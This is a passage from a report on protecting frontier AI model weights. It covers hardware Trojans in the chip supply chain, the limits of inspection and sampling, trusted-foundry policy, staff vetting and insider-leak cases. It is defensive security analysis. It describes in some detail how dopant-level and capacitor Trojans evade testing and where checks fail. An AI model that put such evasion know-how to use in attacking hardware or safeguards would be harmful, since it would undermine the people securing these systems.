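A lab that distrusts one of these suppliers can rarely switch to another. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, Samsung and Intel are the only established chip manufacturers at or near the leading edge, and the three memory firms in the table make nearly all the fast memory for AI chips. Thiergart and colleagues ask for other safeguards where the market is too small to offer a choice of suppliers. They also want security requirements to cover the suppliers' own suppliers, with checks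 down to the fourth and fifth tier. A lab has no contract with most of those companies, so it would need Nvidia's help to enforce the requirements.

The stage at which an attacker alters the hardware determines who else receives it. A change to a mask ends up in every chip printed from it, so thousands of other customers get the Trojan and any of them might notice. Someone who opens a crate in a warehouse can alter one lab's servers without affecting anyone else's.

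### What states have done

The best evidence of tampering during shipping concerns the NSA. In a 2010 internal article that Edward Snowden leaked, an NSA manager described how staff intercepted servers and routers on their way to foreign targets. They took the equipment to a secret workshop, installed devices that would later contact the agency, repacked the boxes and sent them on. One altered device, bound for Syria's state telecoms company, made contact months later. A photograph published in 2014 showed staff opening a Cisco box. Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama, and the company later shipped some sensitive orders to decoy addresses.

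A lab can't have thousands of servers delivered to decoy addresses, but it could order more servers than the Weight Enclave needs and choose at random which ones go inside. If a quarter of the servers went to the enclave, an attacker who altered one would have a 25% chance of getting it in, and would need to alter 11 to be at least 95% sure of getting one in. This makes the attack harder, but 11 servers are not many for a state to alter.

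A state can compromise hardware at the design stage, as Crypto AG's rigged cipher machines show. The weakness was part of the design, so a customer who compared a machine with its plans would have found that they matched. Iran became suspicious and arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992, but the CIA continued the operation until 2018.

A third well-known case may not have happened. In October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to server boards from Supermicro, a US company, at subcontractors' factories in China. It said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story in detail, and the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials. An outside firm hired by Supermicro found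 no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer version in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced an altered board. The attack is technically possible, but the story is not good evidence that anyone carried it out.

### How small a Trojan can be

In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed how to build a Trojan without adding any wires or transistors. Transistors work because manufacturers add traces of other elements, called dopants, to the silicon. Changing the dopant in a few places can fix a transistor permanently on or off without changing its shape.

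They applied this to a design based on the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. A 128-bit key from an unaltered generator has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. The alteration could reduce that to as few as 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, which an ordinary computer can search quickly. The altered generator's output still passed standard tests of randomness, and the researchers chose changes that the chip's built-in self-test would miss. A lab that made its disk-encryption keys on such a chip would see no sign that anything was wrong.

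In theory, a microscope could reveal the change. But according to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), good images of the relevant layer cost 16 times as much as images of a wiring layer.

In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan built a Trojan called A2 into a real processor. The Trojan can be as small as one logic gate. It adds a tiny capacitor that gains a little charge each time a nearby wire switches, then slowly leaks it away. The capacitor never fills in normal use, and the researchers' ordinary test programs never set the Trojan off. An attacker's program can fill the capacitor by making the wire switch rapidly, and the Trojan then gives that program full control of the processor.

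Testers can also look for a Trojan's effect on a chip's power use or timing. According to *Two Countermeasures*, the smallest Trojans these methods can detect are between 1/1,000 and 1/10,000 the size of the chip's design. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, so by that measure a Trojan with fewer than about 8 million transistors could escape notice.

A Trojan inside a Weight Enclave would have to send the weights out to steal them. The outbound data cap would slow this, and a device like the NSA's would have no internet connection to use. Trojans that weaken keys, accept forged signatures or sabotage the model are more realistic dangers, because they need little or no outgoing data.

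### Comparing a chip with its design

The most direct check is to photograph a chip's circuits and compare them with the design. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tried this on four chips made with processes labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm), where a smaller number means a more advanced process. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the researchers couldn't alter chips that already existed, so one team secretly altered the design files. It made ten changes per chip, adding or replacing logic cells, the small blocks of transistors that perform basic operations. The other team had to find the differences.

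The inspection found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. The three it missed were among the six replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. It also raised about 500 false alarms, 360 of them on that chip. A speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells.

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same images with a better method and found every planted change. But those changes were at random positions, and a spy would choose more carefully. Some cells with opposite functions, such as one that passes a signal on and one that reverses it, look the same from the back of the chip, and the method could not tell apart five such pairs on the 28 nm chip. The paper also shows that swapping just two cells in a 28 nm version of an open-source processor would let every program run with the highest privileges. The researchers did not manufacture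 this processor, and a user might soon notice that it no longer blocked anything. A Trojan that stayed hidden until someone triggered it would need more changes.

Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to look even more alike in more advanced processes, though their evidence for this trend comes from only four chips. As a remedy, they propose designing chips without the look-alike cells, which added only 0.013% to the area and 0.022% to the power use of their 28 nm processor. A lab can ask for this in future chips but can't apply it to chips it already owns.

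Checking a current AI chip this way would take far more work. Puschner and colleagues needed about 36 hours to photograph just under one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so one microscope working at that speed would need about three and a half years. At the same rate of false alarms, staff would have to examine about 300,000 suspicious cells. A state-of-the-art imaging laboratory would be faster, and 100 microscopes sharing the work could finish in under two weeks. But the H100's circuits are much finer than the 28 nm chip's, so they would need sharper images.

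The lab also needs the design, which Nvidia keeps secret. Google, which designs its own AI chips, can make the comparison itself. A lab that buys from Nvidia can only compare chips with one another, which would not reveal a Trojan present in all of them. Both studies assume that the original design was not altered, so neither method helps if a spy at the design company changed it, as happened at Crypto AG.

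### What testing a sample can catch

Preparing a chip for these photographs destroys it, so a lab can examine only a sample. Suppose the lab buys 100,000 chips, examines 100 at random, and never misses a Trojan in the chips it examines.

| Altered chips among the 100,000 | Chance that the sample includes one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| All | 100% |

Sampling is therefore a good defence against a changed mask but almost useless against someone who alters a few servers in a warehouse. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten altered chips, the lab would have to destroy about 26,000 chips, which would cost about $900 million at $35,000 each.

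Every server therefore needs checks that leave it intact. Thiergart and colleagues call for physical inspection of critical components before first use and periodically after, with X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. These could find an extra component on a circuit board, especially if the lab compares each board with thousands of others of the same model. They would probably miss a change to a few transistors inside a chip. But an attacker in a warehouse can't easily make such a change to a finished chip, and would have to swap the whole chip for one altered earlier. Checking the key the manufacturer built into each chip against a record of the chip's identity would help detect a swap, unless the attacker had also copied the key.

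Tampering in a warehouse therefore calls for different defences from tampering in a foundry. Nevo wants the US government to map the AI supply chain down to individual components, including shipping routes and where along them someone could tamper with a delivery. The map would help a lab decide where to station guards and where to rely on tests.

### A foundry for secret chips

The US government has tried for more than 20 years to avoid these problems by controlling who makes its chips. *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025) reports that the NSA already had its own chip laboratory from 1990. As new factories grew more expensive, the government turned to a commercial supplier. In 2004 the Pentagon and the NSA started the Trusted Foundry programme with IBM, the only US company that could meet their needs for advanced chips.

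The programme relied on trustworthy people and procedures, with security clearances for staff and buildings. Mak (2015), a director at Congress's audit office, told Congress in *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* that the programme had grown to 64 accredited suppliers by August 2014. Industry officials said that the government rarely used any except IBM, because the others lacked the most advanced technology. Mak pointed out that the Pentagon had planned for sabotage and leaks but not for the loss of its only advanced supplier. A defence advisory board had urged the Pentagon to act on its chip supply ten years earlier.

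In 2015 IBM transferred its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, whose main investor was the government of the United Arab Emirates. US regulators approved the sale, and the Pentagon moved its contract to the new owner. Mak found no near-term alternative.

The trusted factory was also falling behind. *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* (Merritt, 2017) reported that the factory could make chips only at 32 nm and above. That same year, Apple put a 10 nm chip in the iPhone. In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing processes below 12 nm because it did not want to keep bearing the cost. The Pentagon had lost its trusted source of the most advanced chips because of two companies' business decisions.

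The US Department of Defense still buys older types of chips from GlobalFoundries. In September 2023 it signed a ten-year contract worth up to $3.1 billion, with an initial award of $17.3 million, according to GlobalFoundries (2023).

### Evidence instead of a trusted factory

The Pentagon has tried to make it safe to use chip foundries it doesn't fully trust. Under this approach, engineers collect evidence about each chip, such as test results and records of who handled the design. Merritt reported in 2017 that the Pentagon hoped to turn any foundry into a trusted source and to have several advanced foundries available by 2019. The Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025) allows its branches to use accredited suppliers, "evidence-based assurance" or another approved method of managing risk.

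This gives the Pentagon access to far better chips, but it is hard to tell how much safety it provides. Blessing found no public standard for how much evidence is enough, and noted that officials often waive the rules to save money or time. The department's inspector general evaluated the change of approach in 2022 but did not publish the full report.

In August 2026 the NSA published more detailed guidance for custom chips. According to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*, it sorts threats into 18 categories and covers the first of three planned levels of assurance. Rambus, which sells chip-security technology, says this level is for systems whose failure would reduce a government capability but leave essential ones working. A Weight Enclave facing a top-priority operation would presumably need a higher level. The guidance also mainly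 covers single-chip packages, whereas an AI GPU combines one or more processors with several stacks of memory.

### Advanced chips made in the United States

The Pentagon has also returned to the idea of a trusted factory. In September 2024 the government awarded Intel up to $3 billion for a programme called Secure Enclave, according to Intel (2024). The programme is for making advanced chips for the government, not for isolating computers as its name might suggest. Tom's Hardware reported that a separate clean room for military chips would cost too much, so the work has to share a commercial factory. The Pentagon was to provide $2.5 billion but withdrew, and the money came from a law to support US chip-making.

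Intel has since completed a preparatory programme and is moving 18A, its most advanced process, into high-volume production (Intel, 2026). The US therefore has a better chance of having a trusted source of leading-edge chips than at any time since 2018. But it again depends on one company, and Blessing warns that the Pentagon has no plan if Intel drops 18A for commercial reasons.

Secure Enclave doesn't solve the problem for a lab that runs on Nvidia GPUs, because TSMC makes those. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first wafer of Blackwell GPUs from TSMC's factory in Arizona. At the time, the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, so moving fabrication to the US had added an ocean crossing. A foreign service could also recruit an employee at a US factory. The Trusted Foundry programme depended on cleared staff and controlled procedures as well as location, and a commercial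 factory in Arizona would need such staff and procedures too.

### What an AI lab could do differently

The Pentagon had little influence over chipmakers because it bought so few chips. Its needs were also varied and unusual, and weapons stay in service for decades after the industry has stopped making their parts. In *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024), the National Academies, which advise the government on science, wrote that leading chip firms sometimes avoid the Pentagon's business. According to Fortune (2024), companies in the Trusted Foundry programme often struggle to earn a return on its orders.

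AI companies are much better customers than the Pentagon. At $35,000 each, 100,000 GPUs cost $3.5 billion, more than the Pentagon can spend under its ten-year contract with GlobalFoundries. AI companies also want large numbers of the same chip and replace it after a few years. Several labs acting together could reasonably ask Nvidia and TSMC for security-cleared staff, sealed shipments and designs without look-alike cells. But they couldn't credibly threaten to buy elsewhere, and they would probably have to pay for the extra security.

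Thiergart and colleagues say that private companies can use the government's Trusted Foundry programme only for government contracts. Even if a lab had access, a frontier GPU made at 12 nm would lose much of its performance.

But the devices in a Weight Enclave that store the most important keys or enforce the outbound data cap don't need fast chips. They could use simple ones made with a process that is 15 or 20 years old. A lab could design these chips itself, so it would have the design files for comparison, and it could afford to destroy dozens from each batch. Puschner and colleagues photographed nearly two square millimetres of their 65 nm chip in about 23 hours and found every change, and Dorschel and colleagues found no perfectly matching pair of cells on it. A lab could get strong evidence that the foundry had followed the design of a chip that small and simple, but nobody outside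 the chip companies can yet get comparable evidence for the GPUs that hold the weights.

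## Can AI lab staff be vetted as intelligence officers are?

Even if a lab checks its chips carefully, people must install and repair them and manage their keys, and a state can try to recruit one of those people. Intelligence agencies reduce this risk by investigating staff before trusting them with secrets. An AI lab can copy their questionnaires, interviews and reporting rules. But it can't search government files or threaten staff with prison for lying, so its vetting is much weaker against someone whom a foreign service has prepared for the job.

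### How a US clearance works

According to a RAND guide to federal vetting, a person can get a security clearance only if a government agency sponsors them and their official duties require access to classified information. A researcher who works only on a company's own model meets neither condition.

The applicant fills in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a questionnaire of more than 100 pages. The questions cover homes, jobs, foreign relatives and friends, travel, debts, drug use, arrests and some mental-health history, and most go back seven or ten years. Lying on the form is a federal crime. Investigators compare the answers with police, court, credit and employment records and with other agencies' files. For the most sensitive posts, they also interview the applicant, neighbours and former colleagues.

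An official called an adjudicator then weighs the findings under 13 guidelines, which cover matters such as foreign influence, money problems and misuse of computers. Many problems don't rule a person out. A large hospital debt may count for less than a smaller debt the applicant concealed, because a foreign service can use a secret to pressure someone. If doubts remain, the adjudicator has to refuse the clearance.

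Some posts also require a polygraph test, in which a machine records breathing, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions. ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance Frequently Asked Questions* lists three grades of vetting for the most sensitive intelligence. One requires no polygraph, another requires a test about spying and foreign contacts, and the strictest requires a "full scope" test that also covers crime and drugs.

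The government used to reinvestigate people every few years. It now relies on continuous vetting, in which computers continually check criminal, financial and other records for signs of trouble. The main investigating agency ended most periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council, which oversees federal vetting, rates progress on managing risk as "poor", partly because improvements to continuous vetting are late.

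Clearances have become faster. Between April and June 2026, investigations for high-risk posts took 82 days on average, or 67 days for the fastest 90% of cases, which had taken more than twice as long a year earlier. In early 2026, the whole process, including paperwork and the decision, took about five months for the fastest 90%. Most staff could therefore narrowly complete government vetting within the six months that the SL5 Task Force allows a lab to reach SL5, but the slowest tenth probably could not.

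### The five private tiers

Thiergart and colleagues propose a private version of this vetting for labs, with five sensitivity levels that run from SenL-1, for ordinary company access, to SenL-5, for the custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", which the company checks against sources a private employer may lawfully use. At the top two levels, the company also interviews employees and their referees.

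The company places more duties on staff at higher tiers and monitors them more closely. From SenL-3, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From SenL-4, they must also give notice of travel, and at SenL-5, they also face restrictions after leaving the company.

| | US clearance for the most sensitive work | Draft SL5 tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for lying on the form | Prosecution or loss of the job | Usually loss of the job |
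| Records checked | Public, commercial and government files | Lawful private-sector sources |
| Who decides | Government adjudicators | The company |
| Polygraph | For some posts | Mostly illegal for a private employer |
| Later checks | Continuous vetting | Rescreening every 13 to 18 months, plus monitoring |
| Non-citizens | Rare exceptions only | No settled rule |

A spy won't report a meeting with a handler, so reporting rules are more useful for honest employees. They can mention a surprisingly generous consulting offer from abroad before they have anything embarrassing to hide. A company can also dismiss someone for hiding a contact without proving that the contact was a spy.

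Frequent rescreening is similarly limited, because checking the same commercial records every 13 months will reveal a new debt or arrest but not a recruitment that left no trace in those records.

Two-person integrity, the rule that nobody may be alone with a protected asset, partly makes up for the weakness of private vetting, because a single disloyal custodian shouldn't be able to act unseen. Thiergart and colleagues cite the limits of this vetting as a reason to require two people to approve operations on the weights. They call the vetting tiers the closest that a private company can feasibly come to a government clearance, but leave open whether the tiers are strong enough for SL5.

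### What a private employer may not do

An intelligence agency may know that a foreign service recruits through a particular company or scholarship, or a defector may have told it the name of one of that service's agents. A lab can't search the agency's files, so an applicant whom the government already suspects could pass every check the lab can make.

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or suggesting a lie-detector test. An employer investigating a specific loss, such as a theft, may request a test from an employee it reasonably suspects, but it can't dismiss anyone on the result alone. The law lets the federal government test the staff of some intelligence and defence contractors.

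Some US state laws restrict background checks and monitoring. Thiergart and colleagues list California and Illinois as places where the monitoring they want may not be feasible. California, where several leading labs have their headquarters, requires an employer to get a person's written permission before an outside firm investigates their character. It also gives employees the right to see much of the data a company holds about them. A spy could in principle use this right to learn what the security team had noticed, though the law has exceptions. In Illinois, a company that collected face scans or fingerprints at its doors without written consent could owe $1,000 to $5,000 for each violation.

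Other laws would limit what a lab could ask applicants and how it could restrict people who leave. Federal disability law generally prevents employers from asking about medical conditions before they make a job offer, so a lab couldn't ask applicants the questions in the SF-86's mental-health section. California also voids nearly all agreements not to work for a competitor. A custodian could therefore leave one lab and immediately join another, still bound to keep secrets but also still knowing them.

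### Researchers from other countries

Only US citizens can get security clearances, with rare exceptions. A lab that adopted the same rule could lose many of its best researchers. MacroPolo, a US think tank, estimated that in 2022, 38% of top AI researchers at US institutions had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Many of those who studied in China may since have become US citizens, so these figures don't show how many researchers would be ineligible for a clearance.

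A lab that excluded people by nationality could also break the law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars discrimination by national origin, and immigration law protects citizens, refugees and many permanent residents from discrimination by citizenship status. Both have exceptions for certain national-security requirements that the government imposes, but a lab that adopted SL5 voluntarily would not be acting under such a requirement.

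The limits of these exceptions are hard to judge, even for a defence contractor. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had refused to hire refugees and people granted asylum. The company had said that export-control law barred it from employing some of them. The department dropped the case in 2025, so no court ruled on the question.

A lab could more easily defend a policy of asking everyone about specific risks, such as undeclared income, duties to a foreign government or relatives whom a state could threaten. It would also improve security, since a state can recruit citizens too. But questions about relatives abroad will affect immigrants far more than other staff, and a lab would need to show that it used the answers fairly.

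Checking the answers is also difficult. If an applicant grew up in the country the lab fears most, that country's government may control the school, police and employment records. It could forge a clean history for its own agent or refuse to confirm an honest applicant's history. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to screen non-citizens or staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard.

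### Nuclear plants already vet private staff

US nuclear power plants show that a private company can vet its staff strictly when the law supports it. Under Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules, anyone must pass a background investigation, a psychological assessment and a fingerprint check against FBI records before entering a plant's protected areas unescorted. The operator must also run random drug and alcohol tests and train staff to notice and report worrying behaviour. It must repeat the criminal and credit checks at least every five years, and more often for some critical jobs.

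The rules don't require citizenship, though the operator must verify a foreign worker's immigration status. The rules also let people challenge a refusal. Plant operators share vetting information, so a worker rejected by one plant can't simply apply to another. AI labs have no equivalent arrangement, so a spy who failed one lab's vetting could try the others.

The nuclear rules are designed to screen out people who are unreliable, unfit for work or likely to damage a plant. A trained agent with good credit and a calm manner might pass all the checks, so copying these rules would bring a lab closer to good protection against ordinary insiders than to SL5. The rules are a better precedent for legal powers, because Congress ordered the FBI checks and AI labs have no comparable mandate.

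### Why a test catches mostly innocent people

Spies are so rare that even a fairly accurate test will flag more loyal staff than spies. Fienberg (2002), in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, gave an example from the National Research Council committee he chaired, in which an agency tests 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. If it sets the test to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 people fail, nearly all of them innocent. If it relaxes the test so that only about 40 innocent people fail, it misses eight of the ten spies.

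| Setting | Spies caught | Spies missed | People who fail | Chance that a person who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 2 | About 1,600 | 0.5% |
| Lenient | 2 | 8 | About 42 | 5% |

The example assumes that none of the spies has learned to beat the test. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) concluded that people can consciously alter every signal a polygraph measures and might be able to learn to beat the test that way. The Council's committee found no direct studies of spies, and it expected polygraphs to be less accurate in routine screening than in investigating a known crime.

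Polygraphs seem to produce confessions, and fear of the test may deter some people. But the committee found no evidence that a polygraph draws out confessions better than a switched-off machine the person believes is working. It also warned that officials who trust the test too much may relax other precautions. The US Energy Department, which had asked for the study, later cut its screening programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. A lab that can't use polygraphs therefore loses a fairly weak tool, and losing access to intelligence files is probably worse.

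The same arithmetic applies to methods a lab may use. Suppose monitoring software covers 3,000 employees and wrongly flags each one on one day in a thousand. The security team would get three false alarms a day, or about 1,100 a year, and might have to find one spy among them.

Screening works better on a small group that is more likely to contain a spy. Suppose a lab has 30 custodians, and intelligence suggests that one of them is a spy. A check as accurate as the strict test would flag about five people, each with roughly a 15% chance of being the spy. The lab could investigate all five thoroughly and move them to other work in the meantime without accusing anyone.

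### Two cases at AI companies

Between May 2022 and April 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that during this time Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. He downloaded the files to a personal computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning. Prosecutors also alleged that while Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google office to make it look as though he was there.

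A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. In August the judge threw out part of the verdict, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), but the theft convictions stand. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence that Ding had meant to work with the Chinese government. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to Ding, who is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

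The draft tiers would have required an employee at SenL-3 or above to disclose foreign contacts and would have restricted second jobs. Someone willing to fake a badge record would probably have ignored both rules. An isolated network would have been more useful, because it has no route to a personal cloud account.

The second case is unresolved. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer whom OpenAI had hired in July 2025, on a charge of secretly recording conversations. According to the complaint, as summarised in Kanchwala's *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (2026), OpenAI staff found an encrypted recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September, about two days after someone had installed it. Investigators allege that Alfozan was not authorised to enter the room, and that security staff later found a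 similar recorder in his bag. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reported that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights.

Prosecutors say Alfozan was in contact with the Saudi royal family, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). They also say that the Saudi government first paid for his wife and son to leave the country, and that a Saudi military employee later rebooked them. The defence says that the employee is a relative by marriage and that Alfozan's wife left because of a visa problem, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026).

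Alfozan pleaded not guilty in November. A judge then allowed his release on a $1 million bond, and his trial is due to begin in January 2027, according to 凤凰网科技's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026). The defence told the court that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors answered that nobody should assume the investigation is over.

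Whatever the verdict, the case shows how ambiguous foreign contacts can be. Many foreign employees have relatives in government service or take money from their state for study or travel. A lab that collected reports of all such contacts would get a long list of mostly innocent ones. Someone at OpenAI found the recorder by looking behind a television. Regular searches and locked rooms work regardless of who planted the device or why.

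### How few people can run a frontier model?

Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the weights to the low tens of people, and the case for this is mainly arithmetic. The earlier example assumed that a lab is 98% sure of each person and that their choices are independent. The table applies the same assumptions to other group sizes and to thefts that need two people.

| People with access | Chance that at least one would leak | Chance that at least two would leak |
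|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 6% |
| 50 | 64% | 26% |
| 200 | 98% | 91% |

The last column matters if the lab enforces two-person integrity, because a thief then needs a partner. With 20 people, this rule cuts the risk to less than a fifth of what it would otherwise be. With 200, it barely helps unless the lab also makes it hard for disloyal employees to find each other and work the same shift. Changing the pairs at random would help, and the NIST catalogue suggests rotating these duties. But recruitments may not be independent, because a state that has recruited one custodian can ask that person which colleague to approach next.

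Experts who think so few custodians would be unworkable also have a strong case. Keeping two custodians at one post day and night takes about ten people, allowing for leave and training, so 30 could staff only three posts. The escort duties and weekly chip inspections described earlier would need many more people.

Both sides could be right about different kinds of access. A lab might allow 20 or 30 people to approve a copy of the weights or use the keys that unlock them, while a few hundred others repair machines or run experiments without being able to read the weights. This separation depends on the chips and boundary software working as intended. An inspector who can get around them with a small tool belongs in the smaller group too.

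### Recruitment, trust and whistleblowing

Strict vetting could drive away the people a lab most needs. The National Research Council warned that polygraph screening might lower morale and deter people with scarce skills from working in national-security organisations. AI researchers have more choices than most government scientists, as they can move to a lab that has looser rules and may also pay better. A lab could reduce the effect by paying custodians extra and keeping most research jobs in the lower vetting tiers.

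Vetting could also silence people who report danger. According to NIST guidance reproduced by Thiergart and colleagues, "ongoing patterns of disgruntled behavior" and conflicts with colleagues precede some insider crimes. An employee who repeatedly warns that a model is unsafe, and argues with managers about it, could fit that description. If the security team can suspend this person's access, a manager may silence a whistleblower by mistake or on purpose.

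A lab could reduce this risk by keeping safety complaints out of the insider-threat team's files and letting an outside panel hear appeals against suspensions. The draft calls for lawyers and human-resources staff to take part in the insider-threat programme, but they work for the same company as the managers. Lab staff would also need a lawful way to take protected information to a regulator, since an isolated network and a ban on phones make it hard to show anyone evidence.

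Proposals from 2026 try to combine private and government vetting. Gekker and colleagues recommend vetting adapted to sensitive AI work as part of cooperation between labs and government, though their experts did not rank it among the top ten priorities. In June, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* set out two ways to vet people with unescorted access to Weight Enclaves. In the first, government investigators and adjudicators do the vetting. The Task Force considers this the strongest assurance, but it may need new legal authority. In the second, labs use the five private tiers, preferably with information from the government.

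A lab could use the private tiers for most staff and seek government investigations only for custodians. The main federal investigating agency had about 121,000 open cases in mid-2026, so 30 more would add little to its workload. But the present clearance system rarely offers a route for custodians who are not US citizens.

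## How well have intelligence agencies kept their own secrets?

An AI lab trying to reach SL5 would copy many methods from intelligence agencies, including background checks, secure rooms, isolated networks and rules against working alone. The agencies have used these methods for decades against some of the same states that might attack a lab, yet they have lost some of their most valuable secrets. In most of the best-known cases, the thief was someone the agency had vetted and cleared.

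### Two spies inside counterintelligence

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who worked on Soviet counterintelligence, began selling secrets to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, in April 1985. The FBI arrested him almost nine years later. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), the CIA lost virtually all its sources against the Soviet Union, ten of whom were executed.

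Ames barely hid the money. He paid $540,000 in cash for a house, and he spent about $1.4 million in a period when he took home about $336,000. A colleague reported his sudden wealth in November 1989, but the investigator soon left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over. Ames passed a polygraph test in 1991, but the examiners had not seen the results of his latest background check. The CIA did not ask his banks and credit card companies for their records until 1992. The committee blamed "gross negligence" by individuals and the agency.

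Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 to 2001. He betrayed dozens of sources, at least three of whom were executed, and handed over US strategies for nuclear war. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) describes how few checks he faced. In 25 years, the FBI reinvestigated him once and never asked him to take a polygraph or fill in a financial disclosure form. He repeatedly searched the FBI's case system for his own name and address to see whether anyone suspected him. The system logged these searches, but the FBI read the logs only after someone had made an allegation. The FBI spent years investigating an innocent CIA employee before it received information that identified Hanssen.

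A lab could avoid many of these failures cheaply by reading its logs and following up tips about employees' finances. Betrayal by its own security staff would be harder to prevent, since both men worked in counterintelligence. In May 2025 the FBI arrested Nathan Laatsch, an IT specialist who worked with the Defense Intelligence Agency's insider-threat division, on a charge of trying to pass secrets to a friendly foreign government. A lab therefore needs someone outside its security team to check what the team does.

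### Losses by the terabyte

Computers made it possible to steal in months a volume of documents that would fill many trucks if printed. Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered systems for the NSA, removed about 1.5 million documents before leaving for Hong Kong in May 2013. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Executive Summary of Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) says he used his administrator's access to search colleagues' drives and misled colleagues to obtain their security credentials. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) disputes much of the committee's portrait of Snowden and notes that most of the account of how he took the files is still secret.

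The CIA's largest data loss came in spring 2016, when an employee copied hacking tools and documents that WikiLeaks later published as "Vault 7". In 2024 a court sentenced Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, to 40 years in prison for the leak and other crimes. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) gives only a rough estimate of the amount taken, 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes, because nobody had been monitoring the network. Users shared administrator passwords, and there were no effective controls on removable disks. The CIA had still certified the network, which met all the agency's requirements at the time, so a lab that certifies its own Red Zone could also miss serious weaknesses.

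Harold Martin, a former NSA contractor, took classified material home for about two decades. He worked for at least seven contractors between 1993 and 2016 and held some of the highest clearances, according to Dark Reading's *Ex-NSA Contractor Gets 9 Years for Retaining Defense Data*. Prosecutors first said they had found 50 terabytes but later cut that estimate significantly, according to NTD's *Ex-NSA Contractor Sentenced to 9 Years for Stolen Documents*. Officials never found proof that he had shared any of it, according to Reuters' *NSA contractor sentenced to prison for huge theft of classified U.S. data* (2019). Nghia Hoang Pho, an NSA employee, also removed "massive troves" of classified material, according to the Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison*. Neither man needed a clever method to get material past the guards and machines at the exits, which failed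 for years to stop them.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's hacking tools. Other attackers used one of them, EternalBlue, in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017, which caused billions of dollars in damage. Nobody has publicly established who the group was or how it got the tools, so it is impossible to say which control failed.

Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old who maintained computers for the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared secret documents in online chat groups for more than a year before his arrest in April 2023. The Air Force's inspector general found that colleagues had noticed him looking at intelligence he didn't need for his job, and that some deliberately did not report everything they knew.

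More recent cases suggest that agencies have become faster at catching leakers but not much better at preventing leaks. In October 2024, Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst, printed two top-secret documents about Israel's plans to strike Iran, and they soon appeared online. The FBI arrested him within a month, and in June 2025 a judge sentenced him to 37 months in prison. In October 2025, Peter Williams, who had run the hacking-tools business of the US defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty to selling a Russian broker at least eight secret components that he had stolen over about three years.

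### The theft of the vetting files

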